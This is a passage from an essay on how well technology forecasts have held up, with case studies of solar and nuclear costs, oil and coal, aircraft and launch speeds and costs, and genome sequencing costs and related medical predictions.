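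The models have improved since. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts for 2040 with about 570 scenarios from 13 models. For solar plants, 85% of the scenarios had costs above Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast, mostly because the models started from outdated prices that were too high. With corrected starting prices, most scenarios agreed well with that median. For wind, the scenarios and forecasts agreed without the correction. But the scenarios still cover too narrow a range, and none has a solar cost in the lowest 15% of the range that Baumgärtner and Farmer consider possible.

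Farmer helped develop the trend method and co-wrote both comparisons. The arithmetic is easy to check, but solar power is the method's best-known success, so a fair test needs to include other technologies.

### Experts and models on the same technologies

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, gathered surveys in which experts had given probability ranges for future costs. They then made forecasts from similar dates with four versions of Moore's law and Wright's law, and compared both sets with costs in 2019, at most ten years later. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen from water (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

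The models' medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were also much more likely to contain the actual cost, because the experts' ranges were too narrow. But the forecasts from both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that climate policy and changing markets sped up progress across the energy sector.

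The result for the medians is weaker than it sounds. If both methods were equally good, the models would still do better on at least five of the six technologies about 11% of the time. That figure assumes the technologies are independent, but the same policies affected most of them. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns against concluding that models usually beat experts. The finding that experts' ranges were too narrow is more useful, because experts can correct the problem by giving wider ranges. It also fits the overconfidence that Karnofsky found in older forecasts.

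Expert forecasts are also sometimes the only option, because a new technology has no cost history to extrapolate. A short history may not help much either. When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on past data, most outcomes for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% range, but forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the record was short and noisy.

Battery costs have since fallen faster than their long-run trend, as solar panel costs did. Way and colleagues estimated that trend as a fall of close to 10% a year. In surveys by the research company BloombergNEF, the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell by about 15% a year, from over $800 per kilowatt-hour in 2013, adjusted for inflation, to $108 in 2025.

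Experts forecast well over short periods. Since 2011, BloombergNEF's first-quarter forecasts of solar installations have averaged only about 10% below the year's outcome, according to pv magazine, though developers have already ordered many of the panels by then. The same article describes a review of 150 cost scenarios, none of which included the steep fall in solar prices after 2022.

### Nuclear capacity in the United States

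In 1972 the forecasting branch of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a forecast of nuclear capacity up to the year 2000. *Nuclear Power Development* (Bodanski, 2004) says the forecast was based on past trends in energy use and electricity capacity, and calls it "a spectacular failure of prediction".

| Forecast | For | Forecast capacity | Actual capacity | Ratio |
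|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1962 | 1980 | 40 GW | About 52 GW | 0.8 |
| AEC, 1972, most likely case | 1990 | 508 GW | 100 GW | 5 |
| AEC, 1972, most likely case | 2000 | 1,200 GW | 98 GW | 12 |
| Government expectations, early 1979 | 2000 | 340 GW | 98 GW | 3.5 |

Gielecki and Hewlett report in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that the AEC also gave a range for 2000, from 825 to 1,500 GW. Even the bottom of that range was more than eight times the actual capacity. The 1979 figure comes from a scenario by GAO, the congressional auditor, based on what the government had expected before the Three Mile Island accident that March.

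The 1962 forecast was the most accurate of the four, even though the industry had hardly begun. By 1972 the forecasters had much more data, but most of it came from a boom. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, and later cancelled many of them.

Part of the error came from slower growth in electricity demand. Gielecki and Hewlett, who worked for the US Energy Information Administration, report that demand grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973 but by only 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. Over the 27 years from 1973 to 2000, the first rate would multiply demand by 8.6 and the second by 2.2. Even if the AEC assumed the old rate would continue, slower demand explains only a factor of about four. The remaining factor of three arose because nuclear power won a much smaller share of the market than forecast.

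The decline began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and they placed no further orders until 2008. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, by 1974 utilities were running out of money, facing harder terms from lenders and losing confidence that demand would keep growing. The accident then led to stricter rules and expensive changes to existing plants.

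France's official forecasters also overestimated electricity demand. In 1973 they predicted that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but it used 430, according to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power. The state utility still did not cancel a single reactor order, and France ended up with more reactors than it needed. An extrapolation of nuclear capacity would therefore have looked much better in France than in the United States, which shows how much the outcome depended on policy.

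### Why nuclear cost estimates stayed too low

Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States remained about three times too low for decades. The Energy Information Administration's study of 75 plants shows the same error in utilities' estimates for their own projects. The study's figures are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt and exclude interest.

| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at start | Estimate when half built | Final cost | Final cost / first estimate |
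|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 414 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 552 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 683 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 824 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 1,132 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 1,065 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

The average ratio, weighted by the number of plants, is 3.1. The utilities learned something, since their first estimates more than doubled over the decade, but final costs rose faster.

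Slow feedback alone could produce an error of about this size. Final costs rose by about 13% a year from the first group of plants to the last. A reactor took eight years or more from contract to operation, so the most recently finished plant reflected an old design and old rules. With an eight-year delay, an estimate that assumed a new plant would cost as much as the last finished one would be too low by a factor of $1.13^8 \approx 2.7$. With a nine-year delay, the factor would be 3.0. The first estimate for plants begun in 1974–75 was $615, almost exactly what plants begun eight years earlier had cost. The match is worse two years later, when the first estimate was $794 and plants begun eight years earlier had cost $1,062. So optimism must also have played a part. Even when plants were 90% complete, the estimates were about 14% too low.

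Gielecki and Hewlett give several reasons for the rising costs. Utilities moved to very large plants before they had learned much from smaller ones. The larger plants were cheaper per kilowatt in some respects but took so much longer to build that the savings disappeared. Most American reactors were custom-built, so lessons from one site often did not apply to the next. Safety rules also kept changing during construction. Running the plants became more expensive too, as the average workforce grew from 150 in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990.

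A forecaster could have extrapolated the rise in costs only by using estimates for half-built plants. Utilities had stopped ordering new plants by the time enough were finished to show the trend.

### Coal prices

Coal needs a different kind of forecast, because its inflation-adjusted price has no long-term trend. Mining technology has improved enormously, but Way and colleagues explain that miners use up the easy deposits first and then need the better technology just to reach the rest at the same cost. They report the same pattern for oil, gas and minerals in general.

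They forecast fossil fuel prices with a model in which the price drifts back towards its average. Let $x_t$ be the gap between the logarithm of the price and its long-run average:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t + n_t$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the gap that remains after a year, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The variance of the forecast error after $\tau$ years is

$$K^2\,\frac{1-\rho^{2\tau}}{1-\rho^2}$$

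In the random walk that Farmer and Lafond use for improving technologies, the variance grows without limit, but for coal prices it levels off. If 90% of any gap between the price and its long-run average remains after each year, the variance never exceeds $5.3K^2$, which a random walk with the same shocks reaches in a little over five years. Next year's coal price may be hard to forecast, but a forecast for 50 years ahead is hardly worse than one for 20. A late nineteenth-century forecast that coal would always cost about the same would have been right to within a factor of about three ever since.

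### Hubbert's peak and Marchetti's substitution curves

Two well-known energy forecasters fitted curves that rise and then fall. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell, forecast that US oil output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He reasoned that total output could not exceed the amount of recoverable oil, so the area under the curve of yearly output had to be fixed. If cumulative output follows a logistic curve, yearly output peaks when half the recoverable oil has been extracted.

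Hubbert could not estimate total recoverable oil from the production data, for the same reason that forecasters can't estimate the ceiling of an S-curve from its early part. He used geologists' estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels instead. Using the higher estimate delayed the predicted peak by only about five years, because consumption was growing so fast. US output did peak in 1970, at about 3.5 billion barrels, 17% above his higher curve. In the early 1960s the US Geological Survey published an estimate of 590 billion barrels, which would have put the peak much later, so Hubbert's forecast was more accurate than the official experts' for decades.

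US oil output fell until 2008. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale by combining horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, and in 2018 output passed the 1970 record. In 2024 it was about 4.8 billion barrels. A logistic curve with a total of 200 billion barrels and a peak of 3 billion in 1970 gives about 0.4 billion for 2024. The United States has produced well over 200 billion barrels, though this includes Alaskan oil, which Hubbert left out. His estimate of the total depended on the technology and prices of the time. He also forecast that world output would peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but by then it was about twice that and still rising.

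Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, extrapolated market shares instead of quantities. In the 1970s he treated energy sources as competing products that replace each other along logistic curves. If a source has a share $F$ of the market, then

$$\ln\frac{F}{1-F} = a + bt$$

so its share makes a straight line on a suitable scale. Since the shares have to add up to one, they can't all follow such lines. In the version he developed with Nebojša Nakićenović, new sources grow along rising lines and old ones shrink along falling lines, while one source in between takes whatever is left. Marchetti estimated that a new source needs about a century to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, which corresponds to $b \approx 0.046$.

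The trend lines closely fitted more than a century of data on the shifts from wood to coal to oil. Extending them forward implied that coal would dwindle towards insignificance and that gas would overtake oil around the turn of the century. But coal still supplied about a quarter of the world's commercial energy in 2000 and close to 30% a decade later, largely because of China's industrial growth, and gas remains behind oil.

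Marchetti treated the substitution as a process that policies and prices could hardly change. The long, close fit seemed to support this, but it covered only a few transitions, so there were far fewer independent tests than data points.

### Does unit size explain the difference?

A popular explanation for the contrast between solar and nuclear power is that costs follow stable trends for small, mass-produced units but not for large plants built on site. A factory that makes panels can test a change, measure the result and try again within weeks. Adding 605 GW of solar in a year takes more than a billion panels. The study of nuclear costs covered 75 plants begun over 12 years, and the results of each were not known for nearly a decade. A failed experiment is also much cheaper with a panel than with a reactor.

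Wind power fits this explanation fairly well. The turbines, which are made in factories, have become cheaper, but the work on site has not. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines generate cheaper power but are harder to put up, and that this added difficulty offsets what builders learn.

Solar farms are harder to explain by small unit size. Workers assemble them on site, yet non-panel costs have fallen as fast as panel costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute this to standardisation, because panels have kept a similar size and builders repeat nearly the same job at every site. If they are right, the speed at which costs fall depends on how often people repeat the same task, and small units are just one way to increase repetition.

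*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method based on a similar idea. Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much its design must be customised for each site, then used the ratings to estimate how quickly costs would fall. When they checked the method against past costs of wind, solar panels and solar thermal plants, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. Experts seem to be better at giving these ratings than at forecasting costs directly. But the test covered only three technologies, and the researchers already knew how those technologies' costs had changed.

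Some large plants are exceptions and have become cheaper to build. Coal plants are built on site, yet their construction costs fell for decades before rising. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that South Korea's nuclear construction costs had fallen as the country repeated similar designs. Some of the increase in American nuclear costs came from regulation and management, not from the size of reactors.

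The explanation also conflates how fast a cost falls with how predictable it is. Faster progress tends to come with noisier costs, so the cost of solar panels is harder to forecast in percentage terms than that of many products that barely improve. Small units may also make adoption less predictable. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* argues that the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars is particularly hard to project because it depends on many non-technical factors that vary between countries. Unit size therefore helps forecasters judge whether a new technology is likely to get cheaper, but they still need an error range and a separate forecast of how many people will buy it.

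## Finding what keeps a trend going: the record in aviation and space

Small units are one possible reason for a cost to keep falling. A trend lasts only as long as the reason behind it, so a forecaster should look for that reason before extending the line. This means checking whether physics allows more progress, whether whoever is paying can keep paying, and whether enough people want the result. If the customer is a government, it also means checking whether politicians will keep voting for it. Physical limits stopped the growth of clock speeds. In aviation and space, physics often made further progress expensive, and the trend ended when nobody would pay for it.

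### The 1953 speed curve

Supporters of trend extrapolation sometimes say that in 1953, US Air Force planners plotted the top speed of vehicles over time, extended the curve, and predicted that something would reach orbit within a few years. Sputnik did so in October 1957.

The earliest traceable account is from 1961, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* by G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer. It is an excerpt from a longer article, *Science Fiction Is Too Conservative*. Stine writes that members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the curve to persuade their superiors that space flight was coming. By his account, the curve reached orbital speed in late 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave Earth, shortly afterwards. A Soviet probe reached escape velocity in January 1959.

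Stine worked closely with a former head of that office, so he may have heard the story from someone who was there. But he told it after the event, and nobody seems to have found a chart or memo from 1953. Without one, nobody can confirm what date the officers gave or how many other curves they drew.

The 1957 date is also hard to get from the data. By Stine's figures, crewed aircraft reached Mach 1 (the speed of sound) in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952, a doubling in five years. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h, or roughly Mach 25, which is another 3.6 doublings and would take until 1970 at the same pace. Uncrewed rockets were faster. The German V-2 flew at about 5,760 km/h in 1944 and a two-stage American rocket at about 8,300 km/h in 1949, but extending that trend still gives 1966. To arrive at 1957, the officers needed either a curve that kept getting steeper or some knowledge of missile programmes.

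Missiles made the early date possible. Soviet engineers had designed Sputnik's rocket to carry nuclear warheads, so a military budget had already paid for it. Public enthusiasm had much less effect. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of NASA's choices, describes how *Collier's* magazine publicised the rocket designer Wernher von Braun's plans for space travel in eight issues from 1952. Yet the United States had no space programme until 1954, and little money for one until 1956.

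Experts were slow to account for how much governments would spend once they were racing each other. The introduction to Stine's reprinted article collects several of these experts' forecasts.

| Forecaster | First person in space | First people on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, late 1957 | 1968 | About 2000 |
| *Look* magazine's panel, early 1958 | 1970–80 | 1990s |
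| Stine, about 1958 | 1967 | Not given |
| *Look* magazine's panel, January 1960 | End of 1961 | 1967–69 |
| Outcome | April 1961 | July 1969 |

### Stine's curve to infinity

By 1961 Stine had decided that his own earlier forecast was too timid. The speed curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so he also replotted time on a reversed logarithmic scale, which measures how long is left before some end date $T$. A straight line on such a chart has the form

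$$v = \frac{A}{(T-t)^b}$$

where $v$ is speed and $A$ and $b$ are constants. If $b = 1$, speed doubles whenever the remaining time halves. With 20 years left, the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit in before $T$. The forecaster has to choose $T$ in order to draw the axis, so the date of infinite speed is partly an assumption. Stine put it at 1982 and worried that this was too conservative.

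He treated other trends the same way, forecasting that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. The writer Damien Broderick (1996) reported on a mailing list that when he asked Stine about these forecasts decades later, Stine did not back down.

Stine admitted he had no idea how anyone would reach such speeds. He argued that a breakthrough must be coming because the curve could not continue without one. A long trend is some evidence that people will keep finding new methods, but Stine assumed the trend would continue in order to show that the breakthrough it depended on would happen.

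Broderick (1997), in a post titled *STINE*, blames the way the curve joined four or five unrelated histories. Stine himself had noticed that each kind of vehicle gets faster and then levels off, and that the overall curve rises only because new kinds replace old ones. A curve like this can still be useful, since Moore's law may also consist of many S-curves. But chip makers brought in a new generation every two or three years, whereas Stine's curve had only a handful of steps, from horses to rockets. A smooth line through sudden leaps is little help in predicting when the next one will come. AI Impacts, a research group that studies sudden technological change, found at least seven such leaps in the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

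### Where each kind of vehicle stopped

| Vehicle | Top speed | What has happened since | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jet airliner | About 900 km/h by 1958 | About the same | Drag near the speed of sound, and so fuel cost |
| Supersonic airliner (Concorde) | About 2,150 km/h in 1976 | No service since 2003 | Fuel, noise and too few buyers |
| Crewed jet aircraft (SR-71) | 3,530 km/h in 1976 | Record stands | Heat, and satellites that could do its spying |
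| Crewed spacecraft (Apollo 10) | 39,900 km/h in 1969 | No crew has gone much faster | Nobody paid for a trip beyond the Moon |

Airliner cruising speeds rose from about 330 km/h with the DC-3 of 1936 to about 900 km/h with the Boeing 707 of 1958. At that rate, airliners would now fly at about 20,000 km/h, but a Boeing 787 cruises at about the same speed as a 707. As an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, the air in front of it can't move aside smoothly and forms shock waves, which raise drag steeply. Airlines found it more profitable to make flights cheaper than to make them faster.

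Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, so physics did not prevent airliners from going faster. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a large subsonic jet, and its sonic boom led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Its makers had hoped to sell hundreds, yet only 14 entered airline service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France, which had paid to develop it. A forecaster in 1965 could have correctly predicted that engineers could build such an aircraft and still not have foreseen how few airlines would fly it.

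The speed of a crewed spacecraft depends mainly on its destination. Anything falling back from the Moon arrives at just under escape velocity, about 40,000 km/h, whatever its engines. Going much faster requires a more distant destination. From the first supersonic flight in 1947 to Apollo 10, the crewed speed record doubled about every four years. Had it continued to do so, crews would now be travelling at over 40% of the speed of light. Uncrewed craft did get faster, but even the Parker Solar Probe, which reached about 690,000 km/h in 2024 by falling towards the Sun, travelled at less than 0.1% of the speed of light.

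### The plans for Mars

In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, a group led by Vice President Spiro Agnew offered President Nixon several plans for what to do next. One would have put people on Mars in 1983 and another in 1986. The most ambitious also included a 50-person base in Earth orbit by 1980. As of December 2026, nobody has been to Mars, and the International Space Station usually holds seven people.

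These plans show what experienced people considered achievable, though scoring them as forecasts is a little harsh because they were options for a president to choose from. Their engineering may have been sound, but nobody got far enough to test it. The plans failed for lack of money, and the more ambitious ones needed roughly twice NASA's budget at the time.

| Year | NASA's share of US federal spending |
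|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.5% |
| 1966 | 4.4% |
| 1969 | 2.3% |
| 1975 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | About 0.4% |

NASA's share of the federal budget doubled about every 1.9 years between 1960 and 1966, as the United States tried to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Rapid progress in space was largely a result of this spending. By the time Agnew's group reported, the share had fallen for three years to about half its peak, and with the race won, Congress had less reason to reverse the cuts. The planners extended the trend in achievements even though the trend in funding had visibly reversed. Nixon rejected the Mars plans and in 1972 approved only the Space Shuttle, a partly reusable spaceplane.

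### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle was meant to make space flight routine. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) reports that most experts in the early 1970s expected the cost of reaching orbit to fall to $2,200 per kilogram within a few years, and to between $400 and $600 by the 1980s, in 2018 dollars. A 1972 economic study for NASA assumed 514 Shuttle flights from 1979 to 1990, or about 43 a year, but the Shuttle flew only 38 times in that whole period.

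*The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) puts the Shuttle's cost at about $1.5 billion per flight, or $54,500 per kilogram, which is 25 times the $2,200 forecast. Jones's figure is close to the whole programme's cost divided by its number of flights, so it includes development, which forecasts of cost per flight usually leave out. NASA's figure for preparing and launching one mission was about $450 million, or about $16,000 per kilogram with a full load, which is still more than seven times the forecast.

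Most of the error in cost followed from the error in the number of flights. If a programme costs $F$ a year to keep running and each flight costs a further $v$, the cost per flight with $n$ flights a year is

$$c = v + \frac{F}{n}$$

The Shuttle's $F$ was very large. NASA spent more than $3 billion on the Shuttle in 2004, when it did not fly. Spread over 43 flights, $3 billion is $70 million per flight, but over the actual average of 4.5 flights a year it is $670 million. The Shuttle could not have flown 43 times a year, because technicians had to inspect and repair it at length after every flight, and there were not enough satellites to fill it. The cost forecast therefore depended on a weaker forecast of demand, much as Wright's law needs a forecast of production.

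### Launch costs since 2000

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) compiles costs for 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025. In 2024 dollars, the average cost per kilogram fell from $87,023 in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s. It then stayed level or rose slightly until the early 1990s, and had fallen to $3,868 by 2025. The figures exclude development costs and assume every rocket carries as much as it can, so customers pay more.

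Launch cost per kilogram fell much less for the best available rocket than it did on average. *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* (2021) estimates that the Saturn V of 1969 could put payload into orbit for $6,300 per kilogram. Its figures for 2016 are $8,500 for the European Ariane 5 and $5,100 for the Falcon Heavy, which had not yet flown. Terzi and Nicoli found that customers moving to cheaper rockets explained more of the fall in the average over the past three decades than improvements within each family of rockets did.

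According to a statistical test in the same study, the fall sped up in 2010, the year SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, first launched its Falcon 9. Reusable boosters, which people often credit, can't have started the faster decline, because SpaceX did not land one until December 2015 or fly one again until 2017. They probably helped to sustain it, but cheaper manufacturing came first, along with NASA contracts that helped pay for the new rocket.

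A forecaster in 2000 could have predicted the 2025 cost fairly well, but only by including the steep fall of the 1960s in the trend. The average cost in 2000 was probably between $15,000 and $20,000. A line drawn from 1960 through that point would have given a 2025 forecast of between $5,000 and $8,000, which is 1.3 to 2.1 times the actual cost. A line starting in the early 1970s would have given between about $12,000 and $20,000, or three to five times the actual cost. A careful forecaster would have had good reason to leave out the 1960s, because Moon-race budgets had paid for that fall.

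Wright's law would have had the same problem. Terzi and Nicoli find that costs fell by 17% with each doubling of cumulative payload during the Cold War and by 44% afterwards. Over three doublings, costs would fall by 43% at the first rate and by 82% at the second. Even a hindcast using data up to 2015, five years after the decline sped up, predicted too small a fall. Its best version stayed within the margin of error only until 2023.

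SpaceX also avoided the Shuttle's shortage of customers by building Starlink, a network of internet satellites, and becoming its own biggest customer. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* reports that the payload launched each year grew 4% annually from 2000 to 2019 and has grown 31% annually since 2020. SpaceX now launches about four-fifths of the total. The trend therefore depends heavily on one company's plans, and lower costs don't necessarily mean lower prices for other customers. Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026) reports that SpaceX's price for small satellites sharing a rocket rose from $5,000 per kilogram in 2019 to $7,000 in 2026. Inflation accounts for most of that increase, but the price hasn't fallen in real terms.

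### Starship in 2026

Further large reductions depend on Starship, which SpaceX designed so that both stages can fly again. In September 2019 Musk said he wanted it to reach orbit in less than six months. It reached orbit seven years later, on its 14th test flight. Foust (2026), in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, reports that one upper-stage engine shut down on the way up, and SpaceX briefly called off the attempt before going ahead. On the next flight, in November, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning upper stage for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026), but the booster came down in the sea.

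SpaceX has not yet flown an upper stage twice, though it has reused two boosters of an earlier version (Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*). Musk now expects rapid reuse of the whole rocket in 2027. The catch alone is weak evidence about cost, because the Shuttle also came back from orbit and its cost depended on how much work it needed after each return.

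Terzi and Nicoli forecast about $1,600 per kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a proposal for data centres in orbit, says prices of $200 or less are plausible by the mid-2030s. It adds that growth on that scale is unlikely unless companies other than SpaceX also launch large numbers of satellites.

This condition is easy to overlook because the launches themselves would be affordable. Terzi and Nicoli's forecast implies that the world could launch 32,000 tonnes in 2040, compared with 4,900 in 2025. At the forecast price, launching all of it would cost about $9 billion, less than half the $19 billion that the same calculation gives for 2025. But there would also have to be demand for 32,000 tonnes of satellites. If they cost $1,000 per kilogram to build, building them would cost $32 billion a year, more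 than three times the cost of launching them.

### How many more doublings can the payer afford?

When growth depends on rising spending, a forecaster can work out roughly how long it can last. If spending is now $S$ and the most that the payer could afford is $S_{\max}$, the number of doublings left is

$$n = \log_2\frac{S_{\max}}{S}$$

Multiplying $n$ by the doubling time gives the number of years left. In 1966 NASA received 4.4% of federal spending, and its share had been doubling every 1.9 years. If 10% was the most that Congress would ever allow, 1.2 doublings were left, which would have taken until 1968. Even with no such limit, NASA's share would have reached 100% by 1975, after 4.5 doublings, so no forecast that relied on this growth could have held into the 1980s.

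For Starship, the answer depends on who is paying. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) puts development spending at $3 billion in 2025. That spending could double only 0.4 times before it matched the $4 billion revenue of SpaceX's space business, which includes launches. It could double 2.6 times before it matched the whole company's revenue of $18.7 billion, but the company also has other bills and lost $4.9 billion that year. SpaceX can spend more than it earns for as long as investors let it, so a forecaster also has to judge how long that will be.

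Reaching a spending limit doesn't necessarily stop progress. If output is spending multiplied by output per dollar, its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Suppose output doubles every year because spending and output per dollar each double every two years. Once spending stops growing, output still doubles every two years, provided that output per dollar doesn't depend on the extra spending. Forecasters should therefore estimate the two rates separately, including for AI training.

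The calculation gives the latest date by which growth has to slow, but growth can slow much earlier. Congress began cutting NASA's share of the federal budget three years before anyone walked on the Moon, when the share was 4.4% and could still have grown.

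## Going from a trend to its consequences: the record in biotechnology

The plans for Mars failed when the spending they relied on stopped growing. The cost of sequencing a person's genome fell far faster than past data suggested, but most of the medical advances people expected from cheap sequencing came late.

### The cost of reading a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) helped run the Human Genome Project, which finished the first human genome sequence in 2003. It also tracked the cost of sequencing at the laboratories it funded. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* reports that the cost per genome fell from $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022, a factor of about 181,000. If the cost had halved every two years, it would have fallen by a factor of about 1,300.

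The cost fell fairly steadily until late 2007, then dropped from $7.1 million to $343,000 in a year. NHGRI traces this drop to its laboratories' switch in January 2008 from Sanger sequencing to second-generation machines. In Sanger sequencing, a machine reads relatively few fragments of DNA at a time, each 500 to 600 bases (DNA letters) long. Second-generation machines read fragments of only 75 to 150 bases, but millions of them at once.

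Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of reading a million bases of DNA fell 26-fold, but the cost per genome fell only fivefold. The new machines read DNA in shorter fragments, which are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumes that a laboratory using them has to read each part of the genome 30 times, up from six.

"Cost per genome" is also calculated for most of the series. The laboratories were mostly sequencing other things, and NHGRI worked out what a human genome would have cost at the same rates (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*). The figure leaves out the cost of interpreting the sequence.

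Prices have kept falling since the series ended. In October 2026 the manufacturer Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome, the company's own figure for what its machines make possible. Patients pay more; in August Human Longevity (2026) began selling clinical-grade sequencing to the public for $599.

### A forecast made in 2006

Suppose a forecaster in October 2006 had extended the trend from the latest cost, as Farmer and Lafond recommend. The cost had fallen from $95.3 million to $10.5 million in just over five years, which is a rate of 0.434 a year in logarithms, or about 35% a year. For October 2015, nine years later, the forecast would have been

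$$10.5 \text{ million} \times e^{-0.434 \times 9} \approx 210{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

The actual cost was $1,245.

| Date | Actual cost per genome | Forecast from October 2006 | Forecast / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | $6.8 million | 0.95 |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | $4.4 million | 13 |
| October 2009 | $70,300 | $2.8 million | 40 |
| October 2011 | $7,740 | $1.2 million | 154 |
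| October 2015 | $1,245 | $210,000 | 169 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $12,000 | 23 |

Fitting a line to all the data from 2001 to 2006 gives about $150,000 for 2015, which is hardly better. The error shrank after 2015 because the cost then fell by only 12% a year, much more slowly than before 2006.

An error range calculated from the data available in 2006 would not have covered the outcome either. The logarithms of the yearly changes up to 2006 had a standard deviation of 0.20. Farmer and Lafond's formula, applied to five changes and a nine-year forecast, gives a typical error of a factor of four, or about seven if shocks carry over from year to year. DNA sequencing is the most volatile series in their cost tests, but much of that volatility comes from the 2008 break, which a forecaster in 2006 had not seen.

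People who knew what laboratories were building predicted sequencing costs better than the fitted curve did. NHGRI (2006) was funding work on cheaper methods, aiming first for a $100,000 genome and then a $1,000 one. It saw "strong potential" for several of the $100,000 technologies to be at or near commercial availability in less than five years. The cost fell below $100,000 after three years, whereas the fitted curve would not have reached that level until 2017. NHGRI had an advantage over an outside forecaster because its statement was partly a goal that it was paying people to reach.

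After the break, extrapolation failed in the opposite direction. In January 2010, a forecaster who extrapolated the rate of decline since October 2007 would have expected a $1,000 genome by autumn 2011. That April, Francis Collins, a former director of NHGRI, forecast that the cost would fall below $1,000 in three to five years. It first did so in February 2019, about four years after the end of Collins's range and more than seven years after the extrapolated date.

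### Francis Collins's forecasts for medicine

At the White House in June 2000, Collins and President Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome. Clinton said that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases, but gave no date. Collins had made six forecasts for 2010. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010), he reprinted them and judged that all six had come true, "with some caveats".

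| Forecast for 2010 | Outcome | How hard was it to predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | True | Easy: tests for several, such as Huntington's disease, already existed |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | True | Easy: surgery could already reduce the risk of inherited breast cancer |
| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | Doubtful | Harder: family doctors had to change how they worked |
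| Genetic testing of IVF embryos is widely available and fiercely debated | Mostly true in rich countries | Fairly easy: clinics had offered it since about 1990 |
| The United States bans genetic discrimination | True for jobs and health insurance, under a 2008 law | Harder: Congress had to pass it |
| Access to genetic medicine remains unequal | True | Very easy: nothing had to change |

A stricter scorer would therefore give Collins about five out of six, because the forecast about family doctors is doubtful. In the same article, Collins wrote that the consequences for clinical medicine had been modest and that the Human Genome Project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

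The high score is little evidence of a medical revolution, because none of the six forecasts was that patients would be healthier, and none depended on cheap genome sequencing. Medical Xpress (2010) reported a growing consensus that the results had fallen well short of such a revolution, which can be true even though the forecasts scored well.

Collins made bolder forecasts for 2020. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (2001), he and Victor McKusick expected new gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness, and cancer treatment matched to the molecular profile of each tumour. The cancer forecast was partly right. By 2020 doctors routinely tested some kinds of tumour for mutations and chose drugs accordingly, though many patients had no mutation with a matching drug. Genetics also led to a new class of cholesterol drugs, first approved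 in 2015. But the main new diabetes drugs came from older research on hormones and the kidneys, and there was no comparable advance in high blood pressure or mental illness.

Collins had postponed his expectations by then. In 2010 he told HealthDay that most of the revolution would come in the next 10 to 20 years. In *A genome story*, he hoped for a growing list of health benefits over one or two decades "or however long it takes", wording that no outcome could contradict.

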